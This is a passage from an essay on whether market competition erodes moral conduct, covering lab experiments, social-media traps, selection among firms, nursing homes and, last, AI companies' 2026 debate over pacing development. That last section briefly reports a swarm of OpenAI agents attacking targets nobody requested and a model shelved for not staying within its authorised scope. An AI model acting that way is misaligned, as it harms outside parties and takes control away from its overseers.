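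The excuse probably matters most in markets where one trader can do any amount of business. According to *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a conference abstract, Ziegler and colleagues found in 2022 that this reasoning explained a complete erosion of moral standards in markets where people could trade many units. A refusal usually prevents a trade when each trader can make only one, but it achieves very little when a single willing trader can serve every customer. Lending is closer to the second case, at least where a large firm can easily take on more borrowers.

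### Forty-five experiments on one question

The mouse and leprosy experiments each used one way of creating a market and one way of measuring morality. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested how much such choices affect the result. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, randomly selected 50 of the 95 submitted designs, and ran the 45 that teams completed. About 400 people took part in each design, 18,123 in total, and were randomly assigned to compete or not.

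The designs varied a lot. In one, participants earned £0.10 for every puzzle they claimed to have solved, and those who competed got another £0.70 if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival. In another, participants positioned sliders on a screen and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In the competitive version, the best of 25 people at the slider task won £10.

These designs measure somewhat different things. Competition in the puzzle design makes lying more profitable, so people may lie more without any change in their values. The slider prize was unconnected to the later donation, so a drop in giving would be better evidence that competing had changed how people felt about others. In 26 of the 45 designs, moral behaviour affected a participant's chance of winning.

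On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations, which is a small effect. In Falk and Szech's experiment, 46 percent of people let a mouse die when they decided alone, compared with 72 percent in a market. If people's reluctance follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.086 standard deviations would raise the 46 percent to only about 49 percent.

Huber and colleagues also estimate that the true effect varies between experimental designs by about 0.17 standard deviations, roughly twice the average effect. If these differences follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Four of the 45 experiments found strong evidence of harm and one found strong evidence of a benefit. A single careful experiment could therefore find harm, benefit or no clear effect, depending on its design.

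Even the small average is a little doubtful. Huber and colleagues found no clear evidence of an effect in the half of the designs that other teams rated more highly. In four designs, people seemed to drop out at different rates depending on whether they had to compete, and excluding those designs lowers the average to about 0.066. However, participants competed online with strangers for small sums, and a salesperson competing for her job has much more to lose.

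### Trade and fairness outside the laboratory

Studies of real communities tend to find that people with more experience of markets treat strangers better. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Joseph Henrich and colleagues visited 15 mostly small-scale societies. They recorded how much of their food people bought rather than produced, and asked them to divide money with an anonymous partner. Where people bought more of their food, they generally offered fairer shares. This is a correlation, as Bartling and colleagues point out, so it may be that fair-minded societies find it easier to trade.

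In *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023), Benjamin Enke compared the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that stories about trust, helpfulness and guilt were more prominent in groups that used money and traded with their neighbours. He tried to isolate the effect of markets partly by using the location of old trade routes. But folklore records what people thought worth telling, which may differ from how they behaved.

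Comparisons within villages avoid some of these problems. Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco ran experiments with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some residents depend on the market for their living much more than others. In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (2023), they report that market participants were less likely to break rules at the expense of an anonymous person. Market participants also treated strangers and fellow villagers alike, whereas other residents treated fellow villagers better. Devesh Rustagi's *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (2024) also finds a positive link between markets and civic values in Ethiopia.

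These findings mostly concern how people treat someone they might trade with, so they may not contradict the idea that markets corrupt people. A trader who cheats her customers will lose them, so people who trade may well learn to be honest with strangers. The mouse and the leprosy patient are not part of the trade, and nobody loses a customer by ignoring them. A society could therefore become more honest in its dealings and still produce things that many of its workers would condemn. For example, a loan seller might describe every charge accurately while the borrower's children go without necessities.

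The field studies rule out one simple account of goal drift, in which people care less about others the more they buy and sell. The results from Greenland are hard to reconcile with that account.

### Products that their users would pay to abolish

The social media experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues come closer to measuring endorsement. TikTok users wanted $55 to leave the app while others stayed, but they would pay $24 to have it shut down for all participating students on their campus, themselves included. The average user is therefore $24 worse off using TikTok while others use it than she would be if the app did not exist on campus. Leaving by herself would make her another $55 worse off, so staying out costs her $79 in total. For Instagram the total is $53.

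Bursztyn and colleagues found that 83 percent of students who did not use TikTok would pay something to have it shut down, and 56 percent of those who did not use Instagram would pay to have Instagram shut down. Estimates of what users will pay for these products leave out such students, even though the products make them worse off.

A trap like this can grow from a product that at first attracts only people who like it. Suppose using an app is worth −4 to a student however many others use it, while staying off is worth −10 times the share of other students who are on it. When 30 percent have joined, staying off is worth −3, so she stays off. When 50 percent have joined, staying off is worth −5, so she joins. Her joining makes staying off slightly worse for the next student, so later users increasingly join because others have.

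Other people's presence also makes the app more useful. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users to imagine that the other participating students were also offered money to leave, the average payment they wanted fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Users still wanted that much to leave a platform that many others had left, even though many would pay to close it for everyone. Some of them may like having something that others lack.

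The researchers asked users who wanted the platform switched off why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason, given by 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. Others mentioned entertainment, information, convenience or addiction.

Firms can profit from this fear. They usually attract customers by improving their products, but they can also make life worse for people who go without. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which display messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue, so everyone can see who lacks an iPhone. They also found that many people say they would prefer a world without luxury goods and would like companies to release new versions of some products less often. The questions were hypothetical, with no money at stake, so the answers suggest where else to look for traps but do not show how common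 they are.

The sign of the $24 estimate is more certain than how well the amount applies to other people. Women were over-represented among the participating students, and older users may care less about what they miss. But the shutdown would have covered only those students, so they would still have missed what everyone else was posting. The researchers therefore probably underestimated how much users would gain if the platform did not exist at all.

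### How much phone use people would prevent

A person can also use an app more than she wants because she finds it hard to stop, even if she is glad the app exists.

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured self-control in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. They gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Nobody paid them to set limits, and anyone happy with their habits had no reason to. The tool nevertheless reduced use of social media and similar apps by about 16 percent.

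The limits people set on their own use are unusually good evidence of what they endorse, because researchers do not have to decide for them how much use is too much. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, someone who sets a limit does not want to be moved by a particular desire, and she acts on that wish before the desire returns.

Another randomly chosen group received payments to cut their use for a few weeks. They kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Participants also underestimated their own lack of self-control. Someone who expects to manage without a limit will not set a strict one, so the 16 percent probably understates the problem. Using a model that accounts for habits and these mistaken expectations, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

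That leaves about two-thirds of use that people would presumably keep if they had perfect self-control. Some of that use may still be due to the collective trap, because a student who calmly decides to spend half an hour on Instagram may do so only to avoid being left out. The 31 percent is a share of time and the 60 percent of TikTok users who would pay for a shutdown is a share of people, so the two figures cannot be added. The two problems also call for different remedies. A time limit helps someone who cannot stop, but it helps someone who is afraid of being left out only if her friends set limits too.

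### Which effects depend on the laboratory

The evidence that markets directly corrupt people is weak. The large effect in the mouse market disappears in the Zurich experiment once everyone has the same number of rounds. Huber and colleagues found that the average effect of competition across 45 designs was close to zero, and they should have found a strong effect on values if markets had one in most settings.

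Being replaceable has a larger effect, but its size depends on rules the researchers chose. In their groups, one person could destroy everything the other seven had tried to save. Few jobs are quite like that, and workers who are hard to replace can less easily excuse themselves by saying that someone else would do the work anyway.

The consumption results depend much less on an artificial setting, since people made decisions about apps they already used on their own phones. Among the participating students, about half of users were in the trap, and in the American sample poor self-control accounted for nearly a third of use. Both estimates could be considerably different for older people or other products.

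Laboratory studies may also understate this effect at work. In the charity experiment, people became more selfish after one round showed them that others would take the money. A loan seller makes similar decisions hundreds of times a year, and she can see from the sales board what her colleagues have decided.

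## How competition between organisations selects their aims

Suppose a town has two kinds of lender. Careful lenders turn away people who probably cannot repay, and the others lend to anyone. If careful lending earns less, careful lenders have less money to open new branches, and their share of the town's loans falls a little every year. After some decades, most people who sell loans there work for firms that lend to anyone, even though nobody has changed their mind about lending.

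Selection pressure is the tendency of organisations with some traits to grow or survive more than others, whatever anyone intends. It can change what a whole workforce does even if none of the managers or sellers change their values. It also narrows the choice of jobs. If less careful lenders outcompete careful ones, for example, a seller who wants to work for a careful lender has fewer places to apply.

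### What a small difference in growth adds up to

Let *r* be the careful lenders' business divided by the other lenders' business. If the two groups start equal and the ratio falls by 2 percent a year, then after *t* years

*r* = 0.98ᵗ

and the careful lenders' share of the market is *r* / (1 + *r*). After 50 years *r* is about 0.36, which gives a share of 27 percent. After 100 years *r* is about 0.13 and the share is 12 percent. The outcome depends heavily on the size of the yearly fall:

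| Yearly fall in the ratio | Share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49% | 44% | 38% |
| 2% | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| 5% | 37% | 7% | Under 1% |

A modest difference in profit is enough to produce the middle row. If careful lenders earn 8 percent a year on their capital, the others earn 10 percent, and both reinvest everything, the ratio falls by 1.8 percent a year. The ratio can fall even while the careful lenders grow. If they grow by 2 percent a year and the others by 4.1 percent, they do 2.7 times as much business after 50 years as at the start, so their staff may never notice a problem.

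But a little persuasion can offset selection this slow. If 1 percent of the other lenders' business switched to careful lending each year, perhaps because some owners changed their minds, the careful share would stay at half. If half a percent switched each year, the share would settle at a quarter. A century is also a long time for one kind of firm to keep the same disadvantage, so the figures illustrate how far steady pressure could go and do not forecast what would happen in any real market.

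### When selection works against a value

The result needs four conditions, and each of them fails in some markets.

Competition weeds out a value only if holding it puts an organisation at a disadvantage. If checking borrowers saves a lender more in bad debts than it loses in business, careful lenders grow faster and their habits spread.

Customers, staff and investors must also be unwilling to cover the cost. A careful lender can keep up with competitors if borrowers pay a little more for a firm they trust, or if its sales staff accept lower wages because they approve of the work. More respectable firms partly avoid the wage premium that Schneider and colleagues found in industries people consider immoral. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) calculate the net cost of a more ethical choice as the extra operating cost minus the returns and wages that investors and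 workers will forgo. If investors and workers care enough, the more ethical choice reduces the firm's costs overall.

Third, rivals must be able to enter the market or expand. A lender with a protected local monopoly has profits to spare, which it can spend on careful lending or on luxuries for its owner.

Finally, there must be no rule that binds every firm. If the law requires all lenders to check what borrowers can afford, a careful lender loses nothing by doing so. The rule has to cover every lender who can serve the same customers, including those operating online from another country.

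### Competition without limits

The best-known account of what happens when all these conditions hold is *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014). Alexander uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for situations he calls multipolar traps. In these situations, competitors are all trying to get more of one thing, and they can get it by giving up something else they value. Those who do so do well, and those who refuse eventually disappear. In the end everyone has made the sacrifice, and nobody is further ahead of the others than before.

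One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699.

So far, the lake is a collective trap like the loan sellers'. Selection begins when the owner without a filter spends his extra $300 a month on buying his neighbours' farms. These purchases could also end the trap. Each unfiltered farm costs him $1 a month for every farm he owns, so once he has more than 300 farms he saves money by switching the filters back on. He has this incentive because the pollution harms his own farms, whereas a lender that bought up all its rivals would have no such reason to protect borrowers.

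Alexander gives four reasons why the world is not already much worse. Competitors often have spare resources, so they can act on some values that don't help them compete. Physical limits stop people from sacrificing everything. Competitors often have to provide things people want, such as good products. And people can coordinate, for example through governments. He expects only coordination to keep working as technology improves. An authoritarian state might suppress competition within its borders, but he thinks foreign rivals without its restraints would outcompete it. He therefore puts his hope in what he calls a Gardener, a single entity that optimises for human values and is powerful enough to control competition.

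The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already taken a similar argument much further into the future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He disputes the assumption that evolution will go on producing things we value. In one of his scenarios, minds run as software and can copy themselves, so selection that once took thousands of years becomes very fast. Humour, music and play may have survived among humans partly because they helped people impress mates and allies. If more efficient ways of proving one's quality replace them, minds that work all the time will multiply faster than minds that enjoy themselves. In another, minds hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules until no conscious being is left. Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. It could tax or restrict the joyless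 competitors so that the others could survive.

Both arguments describe where competition leads if it continues long enough with nothing to soften it. They do not establish that present-day markets are close to that point. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critical reply, claims that Alexander assumes completely selfish behaviour and that assuming people are just 95 percent selfish can reverse his conclusion. To test this on the lake example, suppose an owner counts a dollar lost by another owner as 5 cents lost by himself. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the other 999 owners a dollar each, which he counts as about $50, so he still does it. He would leave the filter on only if he counted each of their dollars as at least about 30 cents. If filters cost $40 instead of $300, 5 cents would be enough. A little unselfishness therefore protects values that require little sacrifice,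 but an owner without it still earns more and can expand faster.

### Five practices that competition spreads

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) applies the idea to five practices that many people condemn: child labour, corruption, very high executive pay, manipulation of company earnings, and commercial activities by universities. He argues that people blame greed for these practices and overlook competition.

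In his main mechanism, competition lowers the income of a firm's owner. He assumes that she values ethical conduct but, as with holidays, spends less on it when she earns less. Suppose the owner of a shoe factory earns $100,000 a year and would give up as much as 15 percent of her income to avoid employing children. Hiring only adults costs her $10,000, so she hires only adults. Then her rivals hire children and cut their prices, and her income drops to $50,000. She would now give up at most $7,500, so she hires children too, although her values have not changed. This is not quite selection, which would occur in a harsher market where refusing to hire children would put her out of business. Basu models that harsher case in *When Competition Corrupts*. Some firms save money by paying a bribe to avoid installing environmental safeguards, and once the market is competitive enough, they drive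 the honest firms out.

Shleifer's discussion of corruption shows how competition between firms spreads bribes that cut costs. If an importer owes a tariff of $20 and an official lets him off for a bribe of $5, he saves $15 and can undercut honest rivals. Neither he nor the official has an incentive to report the bribe. If the official instead demands $5 on top of the $20, the importer's costs rise and he has a reason to complain. In some countries senior officials also auction off the posts in which people can collect bribes. Honest candidates cannot afford them, so the posts go to those who will collect the most.

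Takeovers can have a similar effect on accounting. A company that exaggerates its earnings may push up its share price and then use the overvalued shares to buy an honest competitor. Shleifer argues that during the technology bubble around 2000, share prices determined which companies bought others, so managers who could talk up the price were very valuable to shareholders, whether or not they improved the business. Universities take up profitable athletics and online courses because the money helps them compete for staff and students.

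Shleifer doubts the usual remedies. Customers may dislike child labour, but in the short run most want cheaper shoes. Protests can influence a firm like Nike, whose brand earns it extra profit, much more easily than a subcontractor with no money to spare. Governments often fail to suppress practices that cut costs. Yet he concludes that competition probably improves conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer. Richer people pay more for ethical behaviour, both as customers and through the laws they support, and he thinks their ethics also become less tribal.

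He does not measure either effect, so his cases show how competition could spread a practice but not how much of the practice it explains. He also says that some of the practices may do good, since many poor families would go hungry without child labour. The optimistic conclusion depends on who gets richer. The shoe factory's owner would go back to hiring adults if her income rose to $70,000, but competition may keep her income down while everyone else's rises. She would then hire adults only if her customers paid for adult labour or her government required it from every factory. Growth would help by removing two of the conditions that selection needs.

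### Why tougher competition may leave ethics unchanged

Dewatripont and Tirole find that the strength of competition makes no difference to how ethically firms behave if they can set their prices freely.

Suppose a supplier chooses a price *p* and a level of morality *a*. Customers react to the net price, *p* + *φ*(*a*), where *φ*(*a*) is how much the supplier's scruples inconvenience them. Each sale costs the supplier *c*(*a*) and does some good for society, *W*(*a*), to which he gives a weight of *α*. In the simplest version, each sale is worth

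*p* − *c*(*a*) + *αW*(*a*)

to him. Now hold the net price fixed, so that he keeps the same number of customers. If he behaves more ethically, he has to lower *p* by the amount that *φ*(*a*) rises. He therefore does best by choosing the *a* that maximises

*αW*(*a*) − *φ*(*a*) − *c*(*a*)

and nothing in this expression depends on how easily customers switch to a rival.

Suppose checking whether a borrower can repay costs a lender $5, the borrower would pay $10 to avoid the check, and the lender values the good it does at $20. The lender carries out the check and lowers his price by $10 to compensate the borrower. Tougher competition makes him more likely to lose a customer by being careful. It also lowers prices, so each lost customer matters less to him, and the two effects cancel out.

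They stop cancelling when the lender cannot lower his price any further. If lenders who skip the check make $40 on each loan, he makes $25 and stays in business. If competition pushes their margin down to $8, he loses $7 on every loan, however highly he values the check. Dewatripont and Tirole find that under intense competition, non-profits and the most ethical firms end up with the same standard as the least ethical profit-seeking firm. The non-profits then no longer make a difference, though the standard may still be fairly decent if staff and investors insist on it.

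The result also doesn't fully answer the selection argument, because the model takes the set of suppliers as given. Even when the careful lender makes $25 a loan, his rivals make $40 and can open more branches. Tougher competition may therefore change which owners do most of the lending without changing any owner's choices.

The more familiar reply from economists is that firms have to serve their customers or lose them, as Smith's baker would if he sold bad bread. This pressure is the main reason competition does so much good, but it works only when customers can judge what they are getting, and it does little for people who are not part of the sale. Dewatripont and Tirole argue that in markets where someone other than the seller sets the price, such as much of health care and education, more competition improves conduct if customers value good conduct and worsens it if they prefer the opposite,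 as when patients want a doctor who prescribes opioids too freely.

### Nursing homes after a private equity purchase

American nursing homes show what can happen when owners' incentives change and customers cannot easily judge quality. About three-quarters of the average home's revenue comes from the government. Patients are often frail or cognitively impaired, and tend to go to the nearest home. Many of these homes have been bought by private equity firms, which buy companies mostly with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit.

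*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) followed about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The study used the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and counted deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it.

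In a simple comparison, deaths rose by about 2 percent in nursing homes after purchase, relative to other homes. But the purchased homes also began to take healthier patients, which hides some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using how far each patient lived from a private-equity home. Patients who lived near one were more likely to go there, and distance was unrelated to how ill patients appeared to be. With this correction, going to a private-equity home raised the death rate by 11 percent, or roughly one or two more deaths for every hundred patients.

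The homes cut nursing assistants' hours per patient by 3 percent, though these assistants do most of the daily care. They employed more registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks, and high-risk patients seem to have fared no worse. Quality declined mainly in homes that received an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, so most of the patients whose care got worse were not paying for it themselves. Interest payments more than tripled, and fees to the new owners also rose.

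One reason for caution is that private equity firms choose which homes to buy, which the researchers could only partly account for. Another is that an earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that quality fell, though it did not look at deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, whose work Gupta and colleagues cite, found that private equity ownership increased the availability of nurses where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced little. This supports the economist's reply, since competition seems to have limited the damage in nursing homes.

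The study is good evidence that owners' aims affect what an organisation does for people, and weaker evidence that competition selects those aims. *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that private equity firms owned less than 1 percent of skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9 percent in 2015. The ratio of their homes to all others therefore grew by at least 25 percent a year, compared with 2 percent in the lending example. Owners spread their aims much faster by buying other organisations than by outgrowing them. But nobody has shown that these owners expanded because they provided less care. The homes' reported profits did not rise after purchase, and the investors may have gained mainly from fees, property sales and tax savings.

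### Firms that nobody can buy

In northern Europe, non-profit bodies called industrial foundations own some companies. The founder sets out the foundation's purpose in a charter, and its board usually chooses its own successors, so no outside investor can take it over. Denmark's many foundation-owned companies, including Novo Nordisk and Maersk, employ around 5 percent of its workforce.

Standard theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because nobody with money at stake can remove a poor manager. If selection punished every departure from the pursuit of profit, they should be rare and short-lived. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data and found that foundation-owned companies change owners and managers less often than others, borrow less and survive longer. Earlier studies had found that their profits and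 growth were, on average, no worse than those of other companies.

This is hard to reconcile with the bleakest versions of the selection argument, but it does not show that costly values survive. Founders may have given mostly strong companies to foundations, and low debt alone would help a firm survive a recession. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a business school's report of a talk by Thomsen, lists the company's survival among the foundations' typical goals, along with philanthropy and support for the founder's family, so a firm may survive because its owner wants it to, without having kept any other purpose.

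A firm can also survive while losing its place in the economy. If it stays the same size while its market grows by 3 percent a year, it has less than a quarter of its original share after 50 years. The foundations do show that one part of selection, the risk of a takeover, depends on company law. If a country lets founders prevent a firm from being bought, the firm only has to stay solvent to keep its aims.

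### The worry that selection is too weak

The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite concern. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that human cultures are drifting towards norms that cannot last, because cultures now face too little selection. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease were common, and when one culture went wrong its neighbours soon replaced it. They have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single elite culture that covers most of the world. Peace and wealth now allow almost any culture to survive, while activists keep changing its norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson thinks low fertility is the clearest result of this drift, and he suspects that rising mental illness and overspending on education and medicine are also results.

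Hanson and Alexander disagree less than they seem to. Hanson accepts that selection still works well on technology and business practices, which one firm can change by itself, but he thinks it is weak for norms that people can hardly change while everyone around them keeps to the old ones. On this view, selection acts strongly on a lender's approval rules but only weakly on the country's attitude to debt. Company cultures may fall in between. In *The End of Culture*, he says that cultural decay is the main way firms now lose value, but a firm whose culture decays can at least lose its business to a competitor.

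Cultural drift in Hanson's sense also differs from goal drift. By "adaptive" he means able to persist and spread, whether or not anyone approves. He lists more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war and dominance, among the plausible effects of weaker selection. Many people would endorse most of those changes on reflection. Hanson answers that a way of life that dies out cannot achieve anything else its members value. He expects insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, to inherit the world if present trends continue. A group of 2 million that doubled every 20 years would pass 8 billion after 240 years, but only if it kept its birth rate and stayed insular through all twelve doublings.

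Hanson supports his account with broad historical comparisons and does not test it. If he is right that selection on norms is weak, that may partly help the loan seller, because a country under constant threat from its neighbours might not be able to keep many rules that cost firms money, such as bans on child labour or reckless lending.

### The economic alignment problem

AI researchers use "the alignment problem" to mean the challenge of making AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with human values. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that the economy has to be aligned first. They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. They argue that an economy built around growth does not reliably serve people's wellbeing or the environment, and that AI will pursue growth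 too because the companies developing it in such an economy compete for profit and speed. In the worst case they describe, a superintelligent system would treat human beings as resources for its own expansion.

The claim about companies fits the selection argument well, because a developer that gives up revenue to be cautious has less to spend on its next system. The claim about AI systems is weaker, because a product need not be built to pursue its maker's aims. A company that seeks growth could still build a system that does what its users ask, and customers would have reason to leave if it did not. O'Neill and colleagues reply that markets respond more to what people can pay for, and to wants shaped by advertising, than to what people need. Allcott and colleagues give this some support by estimating that self-control problems cause nearly a third of social media use. But their estimate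 does not show whether a system trained for a growth-seeking company acquires growth as a goal, which O'Neill and colleagues assert without testing.

A new analysis of 417 occupations found that the jobs most exposed to automation, according to 2013 estimates, tended to be those that people found least satisfying and meaningful. With 2023 estimates, which take account of language models, the relationship weakened or even reversed. AI could therefore take over work that people endorse as readily as work they would be glad to lose.

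Their main remedy is to replace optimising with "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one aim to the extreme. This resembles Neth's advice to stop pursuing a proxy once things get worse, except that the limits are set in advance. They would also turn the core AI laboratories into non-profits under collective ownership, or place development under a national or international body. Dewatripont and Tirole's result suggests that converting a single laboratory would achieve little, since a non-profit under intense competition ends up behaving like its rivals. The need to include all the serious competitors, even those abroad, is a strong argument for an international body, but it also makes the change hard to bring about.

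Post-growth economics conflicts with Shleifer's hope for the long run. He expects conduct to improve as growth makes people willing to pay more for ethical behaviour, so an end to growth would remove the cause of that improvement. O'Neill and colleagues hold that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs. Even if that is true, a family whose income doubles may become more willing to pay extra for shoes made without child labour, even if it becomes no happier.

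## AI companies as a present-day case

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement that competition was keeping each company from slowing down alone. The signers included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. If they described their situation accurately, they were in the same kind of trap as the loan sellers, although they are far better paid and some of them run the firms. But OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work and held back products that year, so the two companies may have more control over their pace than the statement suggests.

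### From a pledge to pause to a call for pacing

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it must take as its models become more capable. Anthropic dropped the promise in a rewrite of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the selection argument predicts, because Anthropic made the precaution that would set it back most depend on its lead over competitors.

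In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out Anthropic's view in *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that AI was doing more and more of the work of developing AI, and that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which systems build their own successors without human help. They thought that slowing down, if possible, would "likely be a good thing", and expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. One company could pause immediately, they wrote, but this would mainly change who was in front. Clark told CNN that he had a gas pedal and no brake pedal, Quartz reported, though until February Anthropic's own policy had contained something close to a brake.

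The employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), they were requesting tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that governments finally seek a global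 agreement. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown and that China's leader dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

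### What the signatures show

A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff, according to an early tally that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The tally compared the signatures with headcounts from LinkedIn. Employees who had not signed did not necessarily disagree, since the tally dates from the evening the letter was published and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

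Signing also carried little risk for most people. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the effort, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing an earlier letter was riskier. Its 13 signatories, all current or former employees of AI companies, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and six withheld their names, according to The Hill. Even with their employers' support, 267 people signed the 2026 statement anonymously, nearly a quarter of the first day's total.

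The wording was broad enough for people with very different views to agree to it. Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, criticised it for understating the danger. thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. But because the wording is vague, readers can learn little from a signature about what the person thinks of her own work.

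Some signatories' comments are more informative. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI opposed slowing down while competitors advanced. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. She and Scholz come closest to rejecting a goal that their employers serve. In a separate post, Geoff Penington of OpenAI said that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

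### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own systems. In August it announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on training its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause that covered the training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August.

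On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced another delay, this time without a preceding accident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready by then. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

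These decisions disprove the strongest version of the claim that companies cannot stop. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within about a week of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5, so it weakened its competitive position at a bad time. Still, a company has commercial reasons to hold back a product that ignores instructions, since customers may leave and victims may sue. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that companies have a choice, because no incident forced it.

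The delay was fairly small, however. Favaro and Clark reported that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every four months. On that trend, falling six weeks behind would leave a company with models whose longest manageable tasks were about a fifth shorter. The real loss may be smaller, since other research continued.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that the dangerous period after self-improvement takes off lasts six more generations of models, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. The difference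 gives a rough idea of how much more delay Amodei would accept if his rivals had to do the same.

Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it meant to start pretraining or when it will. The company had already disclosed the delay in its October stock market listing documents, and it released two new models ten days before the listing on 19 November. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk. The shares rose on the morning of the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to cost much, although index funds were also buying that day.

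Holding back a release may not slow development. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its lead as a result. But in a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the typical respondent already estimated that a preview version of Mythos let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company gave up sales while its researchers used the model to work faster. Responding to Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but said companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

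### Whether the labs would stop if the others did

Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's June statement describes a situation that would be easier to escape. An invented example with two labs shows the difference. Each number represents how good an outcome is for one lab.

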